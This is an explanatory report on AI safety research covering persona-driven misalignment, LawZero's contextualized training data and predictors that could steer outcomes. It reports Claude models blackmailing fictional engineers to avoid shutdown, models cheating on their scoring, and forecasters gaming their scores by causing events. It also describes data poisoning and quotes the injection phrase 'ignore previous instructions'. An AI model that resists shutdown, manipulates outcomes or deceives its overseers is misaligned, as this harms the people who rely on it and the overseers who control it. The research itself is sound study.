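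A test with an imaginary coin is harder to explain. In one version, the user writes that heads means solving a simple probability problem and tails means planning to poison a city's water supply, and the message stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it tended to favour whichever outcome led to the task it preferred as an assistant. The pretrained model it was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

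Here a preference distorted the forecast on a question whose correct probability is known. The network may have acquired a preference of its own, or it may have been predicting text by an author who resembles the Assistant. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle which explanation is right. Either way, the pretrained model was the better source for someone who wanted only the forecast.

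The persona account could weaken as developers scale up reinforcement learning on language models, because more of the models' goal-directed behaviour could come from that training rather than from a persona. Such behaviour does not require a persona. Networks that started from random weights, with no human characters to draw on, have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone.

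### Whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave

If a model bases the AI character it plays on its training text about AI, stories of treacherous machines could make it treacherous. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in their training text about AI. Two of them received synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their training text.

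The test presented 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. Some of the scenarios had also served as the basis for the synthetic documents, and the others had not. The pretrained models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
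| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad examples do harm is mixed. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, removing ordinary discussion of AI from the training text helped considerably, but adding stories of misaligned AI made little difference on the first set of scenarios and none on the second. After identical further training, the model trained on those stories was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time after further training, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The experiments used small models and one training run per condition, and they tested which of two options a model selects, which may differ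 from what it does when it acts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 stories of aligned AI, another on 230,000 stories of misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. In conversation, both sets of stories tended to improve behaviour, and on one test the stories of misaligned AI helped more. This may be because reading about alignment failures of any kind makes the issue more prominent to the model.

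Anthropic got better results with documents about its own assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models' safety training had covered conversation but not the use of software tools, so in these scenarios the models fell back on how AI characters behave in pretraining text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on stories of admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

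Later training may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's result. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections on values into about 10% of the documents their models read. The benefits shrank when later training did not link the assistant to the character in those reflections, and OpenAI's training on mathematics and code may not have made that link. Including the reflections from the start changed the models' choices in new moral dilemmas, but adding them only at the end did not. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit from documents added late, so the best time to add such text remains unclear.

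There is also evidence that document training produces shallow changes. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work in which training a model on documents stating that language models often cheat on their scoring made it cheat more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* discusses an experiment of this kind and points out that documents added in fine-tuning stand out far more than they would in pretraining data. Even simple further training on behaviour removed most of the cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model still became more broadly misaligned when it learned to cheat, although saying much the same thing in the training prompts had worked in earlier research.

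Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later training can override a motive learned from documents. Their models assigned trading ships to routes. One model, with about 110 billion parameters, first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fictional charter of rules, even at the expense of profit. It was then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally, so asking them about their motives would not have revealed which one would abandon it.

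## Preparing data so that claims are not learned as facts

Conditioning leaves the training text unchanged and relies on the user to pick a good author for the model to predict. LawZero instead wants to rewrite the text before training, using a method called contextualization, so that "X is true" and "someone said X" become different kinds of statement. A user could then ask the Predictor (LawZero's newer name for the Scientist AI's estimator) whether X is true, rather than what some author would write.

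*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) calls this step a "truthification pipeline" because every sentence it outputs should be true. Even a false sentence yields the true statement that someone wrote it at a certain time and place.

### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues allow two kinds of record. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, where, and when. Anything that does not clearly qualify as a factual observation is recorded as a communication act.

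The examples below adapt sentences from Bengio and colleagues, from Fornasiere and colleagues and from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*.

| Raw material | Record in the dataset | Claim left open |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer readings from Zagreb | The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F | None |
| "The Sun revolves around the Earth" | Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth | The Sun revolves around the Earth |
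| A Flat Earth Society web page | The society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward | The Earth constantly accelerates upward |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | None |

The open claims are latent variables, which the data do not record and the Predictor has to estimate. The Predictor can also consider a claim without accepting it by using factual syntax, the form reserved for statements about the world.

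The cautious default makes sense because mistaking a false claim for a fact does much more harm than mistaking a fact for a claim. If the conversion labels a sound measurement as a claim, the Predictor can still conclude from other evidence that the claim is true. But if the conversion labels a false claim as a fact, the ideal answer that training aims for gives that claim a probability of 1, and no contrary evidence can lower it.

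LawZero's own examples do not always follow the rule. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero does the same with "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Scientists inferred both from many measurements, and the 2026 paper otherwise treats published theories as communication acts. Someone would have to decide which scientific conclusions are settled enough to count as facts.

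Measurements raise a similar problem because most of them reach a dataset through somebody's report, and a report of a trial with invented patients can look just like a report of a sound one. Bengio would classify claims in scientific papers as communication acts, while the 2026 paper would draw factual data from observations in medical studies.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and they leave its empirical validation to future work. They require the Predictor to train only on contextualized data, which rules out starting from an existing language model except in comparison experiments. A developer would therefore have to convert an entire training set before learning whether the approach works. In principle the conversion loses nothing, since a Predictor trained on data that records who wrote what can still estimate how a text continues.

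### How much a claim should count

Suppose a drug company announces that its new pill lowers blood pressure. Call this claim X, and give it a prior probability of 0.5. The company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if X were true and 0.6 if it were false, because it wants to sell the pill either way. By Bayes' rule,

P(X | announcement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

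The announcement multiplies the odds of X by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Three sources with the same reliability and unrelated errors together multiply the odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, which gives a probability of 0.77. A website that reprints every company announcement would reprint this one whether or not the pill works, so the reprint doesn't change the odds.

| Evidence | Odds of X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
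| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| One source | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| One source and any number of copies | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Three independent sources | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| Three independent sources, and a measurement 20 times likelier if X is false | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Ten copies mistaken for ten independent sources | 58 | 0.98 |

Ordinary pretraining has no such protection against copies. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on it would repeat the claim, and each further copy would make the error harder to correct. In a contextualized dataset, the same copies would mainly teach the Predictor about the people who post them. But this works only if the Predictor can detect the copying, as the last row of the table shows.

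The Predictor also has to estimate the 0.9 and the 0.6, perhaps by comparing the company's earlier announcements with measured results, if the dataset contains any.

### The Explainer

With attribution alone, the Predictor could still become an ordinary language model that keeps better track of who tends to say what, without ever estimating whether any of it is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that, whenever a record contains a claim X, "X is true" be among the hidden statements the system uses to explain the record.

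A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes these hidden statements, as the generator does in Fornasiere and colleagues' work. For the drug company's announcement, it must propose "the pill lowers blood pressure", and it might add "the company is short of money" or "the company's own trial failed". The Explainer does not determine which statements are true, because the Predictor assigns all the probabilities.

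With X as the only hidden statement, the Predictor's probability that the company makes the announcement is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Its estimate of X is part of this sum. Training the network to predict announcements better can therefore also change its estimates about pills. Bengio describes this as forcing the model to decide, at every step, whether what somebody said was true.

The Explainer can also improve answers after training. Suppose a user asks whether a new trial will show a benefit, and the chance of that is 0.8 if the pill works and 0.1 if it does not. If X has probability 0.60, the answer is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. Real questions involve too many possible hidden statements to add up, so the system samples a few small sets of them from the Explainer, has the Predictor evaluate each set, and averages the results. Users can read the sampled statements as an explanation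 of the answer.

### Do networks learn which sources to trust?

No published experiment has tested the whole design, but several have tested whether networks use source labels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on invented aliases for famous people. Each definition linked an alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and carried one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the training questions and answers about the alias, and definitions with the other never did.

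The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, this time without questions to check them against. The model learned more from the definitions tagged as reliable, although nothing in this second stage rewarded it for doing so. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. In tests on models of other sizes, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters.

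Two further results are less encouraging for contextualization. When the tags were right for 95% of the aliases instead of all of them, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true definitions with the bad one, so it had learned to rely on the tag more than on the evidence. In one test, it also learned more from a tag it had never seen before than from the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. All of these results came from toy data.

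In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 realistic synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, along with the same amount of ordinary web text. For most of the 24 claims they tried, the trained model used the falsehood in related tasks and defended it when challenged. This typically began between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Telling the trained model that it had just been taught something false, and asking it to reason from first principles, lowered its belief only slightly.

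These results support LawZero's diagnosis, because consistent repetition was enough to implant a falsehood. They also suggest naming a source in each document will not fix the problem if the training method stays the same. Slocum and colleagues used ordinary next-word training, with no hidden statement about whether each claim was true. LawZero most needs an experiment that tests whether adding such statements would have protected the model, and nobody has published one.

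Source labels help models learn faster. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a model with 1.6 billion parameters that saw each document's web address before its text matched standard training with 33% less data. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar gain from addresses, with training on 60 billion tokens matching standard training on 100 billion, but no gain from quality scores or topic labels. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), detailed quality scores also speed up training, but combining them with addresses doesn't help further.

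Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models on artificial languages with a known hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from short prompts. With longer prompts, they caught up and then did better at the task. This could matter for the Predictor, because plain factual questions are often short and come without a source. None of the pretraining experiments measured whether a model could tell a true claim from a false one.

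### Scarce facts and drifting meanings

Outside science and mathematics, nearly every record will be a communication act, so the Predictor might learn what factual syntax means for chemistry but not for politics. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer solves this, because each recorded claim makes the Predictor estimate a factual statement on the same subject.

This gives the Predictor practice but does not give it the correct answers. It has to apply what it learned in well-measured subjects to poorly measured ones, where the link between what people say and what is true may be different. For example, weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but nobody may ever check a political commentator's account of why a government fell.

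A related worry is that "X is true" could come to mean something else inside the network. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named this problem. He had arguments that the meaning should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out.

Until the 1980s, doctors widely blamed stomach ulcers on stress, although a bacterium causes many of them. In a Predictor trained on medical writing from before this was known, the hidden statement "stress causes most ulcers" might keep its literal meaning, or it might come to mean "doctors believe that stress causes most ulcers". The second is possible because doctors' beliefs explain the contents of the textbooks at least as well as the facts do. If that happened, a user asking a factual question would get the consensus of the time with a high probability attached.

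Two assumptions in the 2026 paper are supposed to prevent this. The first, "factual latent dominance", holds that with enough data, the best explanations will typically give a central role to facts about the world and not only to facts about who said what. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that one fact can explain many statements. If a compound is toxic, that fact explains laboratory reports, warning labels and news stories in several languages. Facts also constrain one another, whereas people can make statements that contradict each other.

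The first assumption is not enough by itself, because a network could represent the right facts but attach the wrong words to them. The second assumption, "adequate natural language semantics", is that with enough data and computation the Predictor will not confidently rule out the meaning its users intend, unless the evidence does. The argument is that the same words occur in measurements, claims, translations and contradictions, so a distorted meaning might fit some of these but would need a more complicated explanation to fit them all.

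Bengio and colleagues present both as premises that need testing. The case for them is strong where sources disagree or where measurements have exposed the sources' mistakes. It is much weaker where everyone makes the same mistake and nothing in the dataset contradicts it, which is also where an AI that knows more than people would be most useful.

The proposed tests include asking the same question in factual and communication syntax, rewording or translating it, and checking whether the answers contradict one another. Another is to ask factual questions in subjects that the dataset covers mainly through claims. A Predictor that had learned only expert opinion could pass many of these tests, since expert opinion is usually consistent and stays the same when translated. A harder test would be to train on data from before a major discovery, then check whether the factual answers ever depart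 from the consensus toward the truth.

### Claims that may have no truth value

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization does not have to settle this, because everyone can agree on whether a particular person said it. They would likewise treat "Red is the best color" as a record of what someone said, which expresses that person's preference.

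This works for the record but not entirely for the Explainer, which must propose "X is true" whenever somebody asserts X. The designers must first decide whether someone who says "torture is wrong" is asserting a claim, to which that requirement would apply, or expressing an attitude. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy guarantees to claims that have a definite truth value, and they do not promise that the Predictor would discover moral truths if there are any.

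The Predictor could still be useful on moral questions if the people using it chose which moral principle to apply. LawZero expects it to estimate whether an action would violate that principle, without aiming to uphold it.

### Poisoned data

Anyone who can publish online can try to plant falsehoods in a training set. Contextualization gives some protection, because a planted claim enters the data only as something a source said and competes with other explanations. It also gives some protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that an AI system will read. The Predictor would process "ignore previous instructions" as words that somebody wrote, and nothing in its training teaches it to obey them.

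An attacker could respond by making related sources look independent. In the drug example, ten websites secretly run by one company would raise the claim's probability to 0.98 if they appeared unconnected. Bengio stresses securing the collection process, for example by confirming that a page came from the site it names. That check would catch a forged address but not ten genuine websites with the same hidden owner.

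Getting a falsehood labeled as a fact would be even more damaging. Results from Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a network could be more likely to absorb a falsehood if its label has been reliable in the past. The program that separates facts from claims is therefore the most likely target. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualization does not rule out attacks on that program or systematic manipulation of the training data. Their formal analysis assumes that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect.

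## Training a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers

Contextualization determines what a predictor learns from, but developers also have to decide how to score its answers. If a system scores better when its forecasts come true, it can raise its score by making them come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that their own team will lose and then throws the match.

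A predictor that only outputs numbers can do something similar if people act on the numbers. The forecast then changes the probability of the event it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction.

### How a reward for accuracy becomes a reward for steering

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below one half, most savers leave their money in the bank, and the probability of a run is 0.05. If the forecast is one half or more, savers rush to withdraw, and the probability is 0.99.

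Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are both self-consistent, meaning that each is correct once people have read it. Now suppose the developers score the system by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a run, 0 for no run). If *p* is the forecast and *q* is the probability of a run after publication, the expected squared error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how wrong the forecast is, and q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is.

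| Forecast *p* | Probability of a run *q* | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.0475 | 0.1100 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.1521 | 0.0099 | 0.1620 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If nobody read the forecast, the system could not change *q* and would score best by reporting it accurately. Once the newspaper prints the forecast, the system can also improve its score by making the event more certain. Its expected error is almost five times lower if it forecasts the run and thereby causes it. It can do this without misreporting, because 0.99 is an accurate forecast.

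Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme case of the same logic in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They argue that life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead.

The reward can also make forecasts less accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a smoother version of the bank run, in which the probability of a run rises gradually with the forecast. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are accurate, because each leads to a run with exactly that probability. But a forecast of 1 has the lowest expected squared error, even though it leads to a run with probability 0.946. Its expected error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

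### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward the system only when its answer could not have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle:

1. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it.
2. If the draw does not hide it, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
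3. In the rare cases where the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. If savers stay calm when the newspaper prints nothing, that forecast is 0.05. Forecasting 0.99 would give an expected squared error of about 0.93, because no saver would have read the forecast and panicked. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an extremely intelligent oracle that would otherwise use its answers to escape confinement. Escaping earns it nothing, because it can gain no more reward by the time anyone reads the answer. Armstrong (2019) adds in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the approach also works for a plain sequence predictor, which has no reward function.

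A forecast that assumes nobody will read it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit was the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. If a company would earn 6 with no public forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. In the experiment, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on public ones did not.

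For warnings, this inaccuracy is often an advantage. A forecast that a dam will fail if nobody reads the warning is useful because engineers can repair the dam. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that, in general, people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Operators would then not have to withhold real answers, but the forecasts would be only as good as that imagined world.

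The original design learns only from answers that are actually hidden, and each must address a question that an automatic system can score. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

Operators must also avoid repeating a question when its answer was hidden. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate that people will read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect this to be a problem in practice, because users who want an answer will rephrase the question until they get one.

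Two counterfactual oracles can together produce a self-fulfilling forecast, even though each is scored only on its hidden answers. Suppose two newspapers each use one to forecast the bank run, and each hides its own oracle's answers at random. If one paper prints a 0.99 probability of a run, a run is very likely whether or not the other paper prints its forecast. The second oracle should then forecast 0.99 as well, and the same holds in reverse. Hiding both answers at the same time would prevent this, but the newspapers would have to coordinate.

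Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. This makes escape much harder but does little to prevent the bank run, since a single "yes" is enough to start it. So they advise against asking such an oracle any question where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely.

### Changing the scoring rule

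Another approach is to publish every forecast and look for a score that doesn't reward influencing the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

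Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem affects every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report is best). For each such rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

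Even a small influence on the outcome can make an inaccurate forecast score better than an accurate one. Suppose raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by two, and 20% is the only forecast that matches the probability it produces. A forecaster scored by squared error does best by saying 10%, which lowers the true probability to 18%. The expected error falls from 0.160 to 0.154 because the event becomes slightly more predictable, which outweighs the inaccuracy. For yes-or-no questions under squared error, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the true probability by at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. Here that limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the forecaster's error.

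For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make a forecast's error as small as designers like, provided its influence on the outcome has a known limit. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. An error near two thirds might matter exponentially more than one near one half, and a system trained on such a score could become poor at forecasting where the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even where the special rules work, they give some self-consistent forecasts higher scores than others, so the system keeps an incentive to steer the outcome.

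Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each way people might respond. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half. In this example, distancing always prevents a surge in infections, and a surge always occurs without it. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, because a high probability leads officials to prevent the surge and a low one leads them to allow it. A pair of forecasts can be correct if it gives a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Publishing the pair may change what officials do, but not what follows from each choice. Climate scientists forecast this way when they give temperatures for different emission scenarios.

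Conditional forecasts ensure that a correct answer exists, but a forecaster can still gain by misreporting. Suppose a regulator will choose whichever of two rescue plans has the lower forecast chance of a bank run. The true chance is 20% under plan A and 95% under plan B. If the forecaster reports 100% for A and 95% for B, the regulator picks B. Only the forecast for B is tested, and it is accurate, with an expected squared error of 0.0475. Honest forecasts would have led to plan A and a higher expected error of 0.16.

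Boeken and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and offer two ways around it. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the person making it, plus a suitably scaled accuracy score. This may suit a human adviser, but it gives an AI system a stake in the outcome, which is what separating knowledge from goals is meant to avoid. The other is to score only an unbiased estimate of how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. In the bank example this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q), so causing a run would no longer improve the score. But (p − q)² contains *q*², which no score based on a single outcome can estimate without bias. Two independent outcomes under the same forecast would be enough, but a given bank in a given week produces only one.

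### Keeping consequences out of training

LawZero keeps the scoring rule largely unchanged but restricts what the score can depend on. It requires consequence-invariance, which means that no part of training may reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice among checkpoints, the copies of the network that developers save during training.

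| What training uses | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Fit to a fixed set of past records | Yes |
| Questions about what would follow if the system published a given answer | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint by its results on the fixed records | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on what happened after the system answered | No |
| Choosing a checkpoint by how accurate its forecasts proved after deployment | No |
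| Rewarding answers for the future performance they are expected to bring | No |

Choosing between checkpoints can have the same effect as reinforcement learning. Suppose developers test two copies on many similar banks, and one always forecasts a 0.05 probability of a run while the other always forecasts 0.99. Runs happen about as often as each copy predicts, but their average squared errors are about 0.0475 and 0.0099. Developers who keep the copy with the smaller error have selected the one that causes bank runs, without rewarding it for doing so.

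The past runs in a fixed dataset were settled before the predictor made its forecast, so the forecast cannot change *q*. The predictor can reduce its error only by matching the evidence. A fixed dataset also removes any training reward for giving a worse answer now to make later questions easier. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make it harder to carry out a plan spread over many answers.

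The predictor still has to account for its own influence, or it will make the same mistake as the oracle that forecast a profit of 6. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a published answer as an intervention, something done to the world from outside. In the notation of causal modelling, the quantity to predict is P(run | do(publish *q*)), the probability of a run if somebody sets the published forecast to *q*.

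Setting the forecast to *q* by hand affects only what happens next and gives no evidence about the past, so it differs from asking how likely a run is given that a forecast of *q* appeared. A newspaper that forecasts 0.99 probably has evidence that the bank was already in trouble, so reading the forecast should change one's beliefs about the bank's past. When training uses a scenario in which the forecast is set by hand, it does not correct the answer based on the imagined consequences of that answer.

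Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these questions is an open problem. Past records contain many human forecasts but few or none from the new system, and savers may trust it more or less than they trust economists. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the dataset. It is uncertain how well lessons from these situations would carry over to a bank.

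Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. A consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the predictor's prior beliefs unchanged. They prove that the ideal Bayesian posterior has this property. They do not expect a partly trained network to have it exactly, so they require only that the training process treat the reshuffled versions alike.

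In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time. People publish the predictor's probability that the next step will be to the right, and publishing any probability between 25% and 75% makes it the true one. A predictor trying to move the marker to +10 could say 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. Checking the forecasts for accuracy would not reveal this goal, because they would all be accurate.

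Consequence-invariance would rule it out. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so a predictor that gives 75% at +5 must give 25% at −5, and this pushes the marker away from +10. But a predictor could still drive the marker towards 0, because 0 stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries a situation has, and few real situations are as symmetrical as this one. For example, a bank run and a quiet month are not interchangeable in the way left and right are here. Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is difficult to certify from outside, and that more work is needed on how the mathematical definition relates to the plain ban on training signals.

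### Who chooses between self-consistent forecasts

Treating publication as an intervention gives the bank two acceptable answers, and accuracy alone cannot decide between them. LawZero gives the choice to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the predictor:

1. The scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of a run under each candidate forecast.
2. It keeps the candidates that satisfy *q* = P(run | do(publish *q*)), here 0.05 and 0.99.
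3. It picks one by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of a specified harm.

For the bank, this means publishing 0.05. The system as a whole has then steered the world toward a goal, but people chose that goal, and it appears in code that others can inspect. As part of its deployment check, the same scaffold can also withhold an answer that looks too dangerous to release.

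Rubi and Johannes argue that choosing the self-consistent forecast that is better for humanity raises the same question of values that oracles were supposed to avoid. LawZero's arrangement makes this question visible but does not resolve it. Almost everyone would prefer a solvent bank, but either a forecast that share prices will rise or one that they will fall could come true if trusted, and each would benefit different people. Whoever writes the criteria for choosing between such forecasts would have considerable power over markets.

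When no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to publish one that comes as close as possible. In the epidemic example, the closest forecast is 50%, which is just low enough that officials do nothing, and infections are then certain to surge. The pair of conditional forecasts would help officials much more, so a good scaffold would need a rule for changing the question as well as one for choosing the answer.

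### Whether a predictor would pursue consequences anyway

A predictor might steer the world even if its training doesn't reward steering. The online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that this could happen even if developers train the predictor only on fixed data. A consequentialist here is a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. The essay argues that very hard prediction problems favour general methods over collections of narrow rules, and that consequentialist reasoning is unusually general. Such a system could predict well throughout training, because that is its best option there, and begin to influence the world only after deployment. It could work out how to do this from its knowledge of the world, without trial and error.

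A critic in the discussion below the essay objected that this assumes a consequentialist that is already fully formed. Developers fit a model to past observations through many small corrections. An early, clumsy consequentialist would sometimes fail to recognize that it was in training and distort a forecast to influence events. The distortion would make the forecast less accurate on the fixed data, so the next correction would weaken whatever caused it. If the model were instead trained on live outcomes, a successful attempt at influence could earn a better score, and training could strengthen the tendency behind it.

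The critic also pointed out that a good training score is compatible with almost any behaviour afterwards. A model that predicts perfectly in training and then only prints error messages would score as well as one that keeps predicting, so the score alone doesn't explain why training would produce a consequentialist in particular. The essay's author replied that a weak consequentialist might behave like an honest predictor until it was capable enough to deceive, so the corrections would have nothing to remove.

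The critic has the stronger argument about rewards, because on fixed data a forecast altered to influence events can only lose accuracy. But the essay's claim about generality concerns what kind of machinery is good at prediction, and doesn't depend on rewarding influence. A predictor might need planning ability to forecast what planners will do. Having that ability is different from using it to choose its own answers, and neither side offers an experiment showing how readily one leads to the other. Bengio and colleagues rely on a separate argument that dangerous goals would rarely arise by accident.

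Rubi and Johannes also point out that if the historical data contain no case in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome, several kinds of predictor fit the data equally well. One forecasts the real world, including its own influence. Another forecasts what would happen if it gave no forecast. A third takes its influence into account and picks whichever self-consistent forecast is easiest to get right. They think the safest kind is a predictor that doesn't take any of its effects into account, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and don't know how to make it more likely.

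LawZero puts the answer's influence into the question, so that the predictor does not have to decide whether to take it into account. A question about what happens if 0.05 is published, written do(publish 0.05), has one correct answer, so the predictor has no choice between futures. This closes the gap if the predictor learns to take such questions literally, which again depends on evaluating them accurately, an unsolved problem.

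### What happens when developers retrain

A predictor trained only on old data soon goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happens after deployment and use it in a later training run, as ordinary contextualized records. The obvious objection is that this restores the loop over a longer period, because the predictor's answers affect the world and new data from the world shape the next predictor.

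They reply that each training run still uses records that nothing in that run can change. If a predictor caused a bank run last year, this year's training doesn't reward it for doing so, and its successor only learns that the bank run happened. The feedback loop therefore gives later predictors information about the effects of past answers but doesn't reward those effects.

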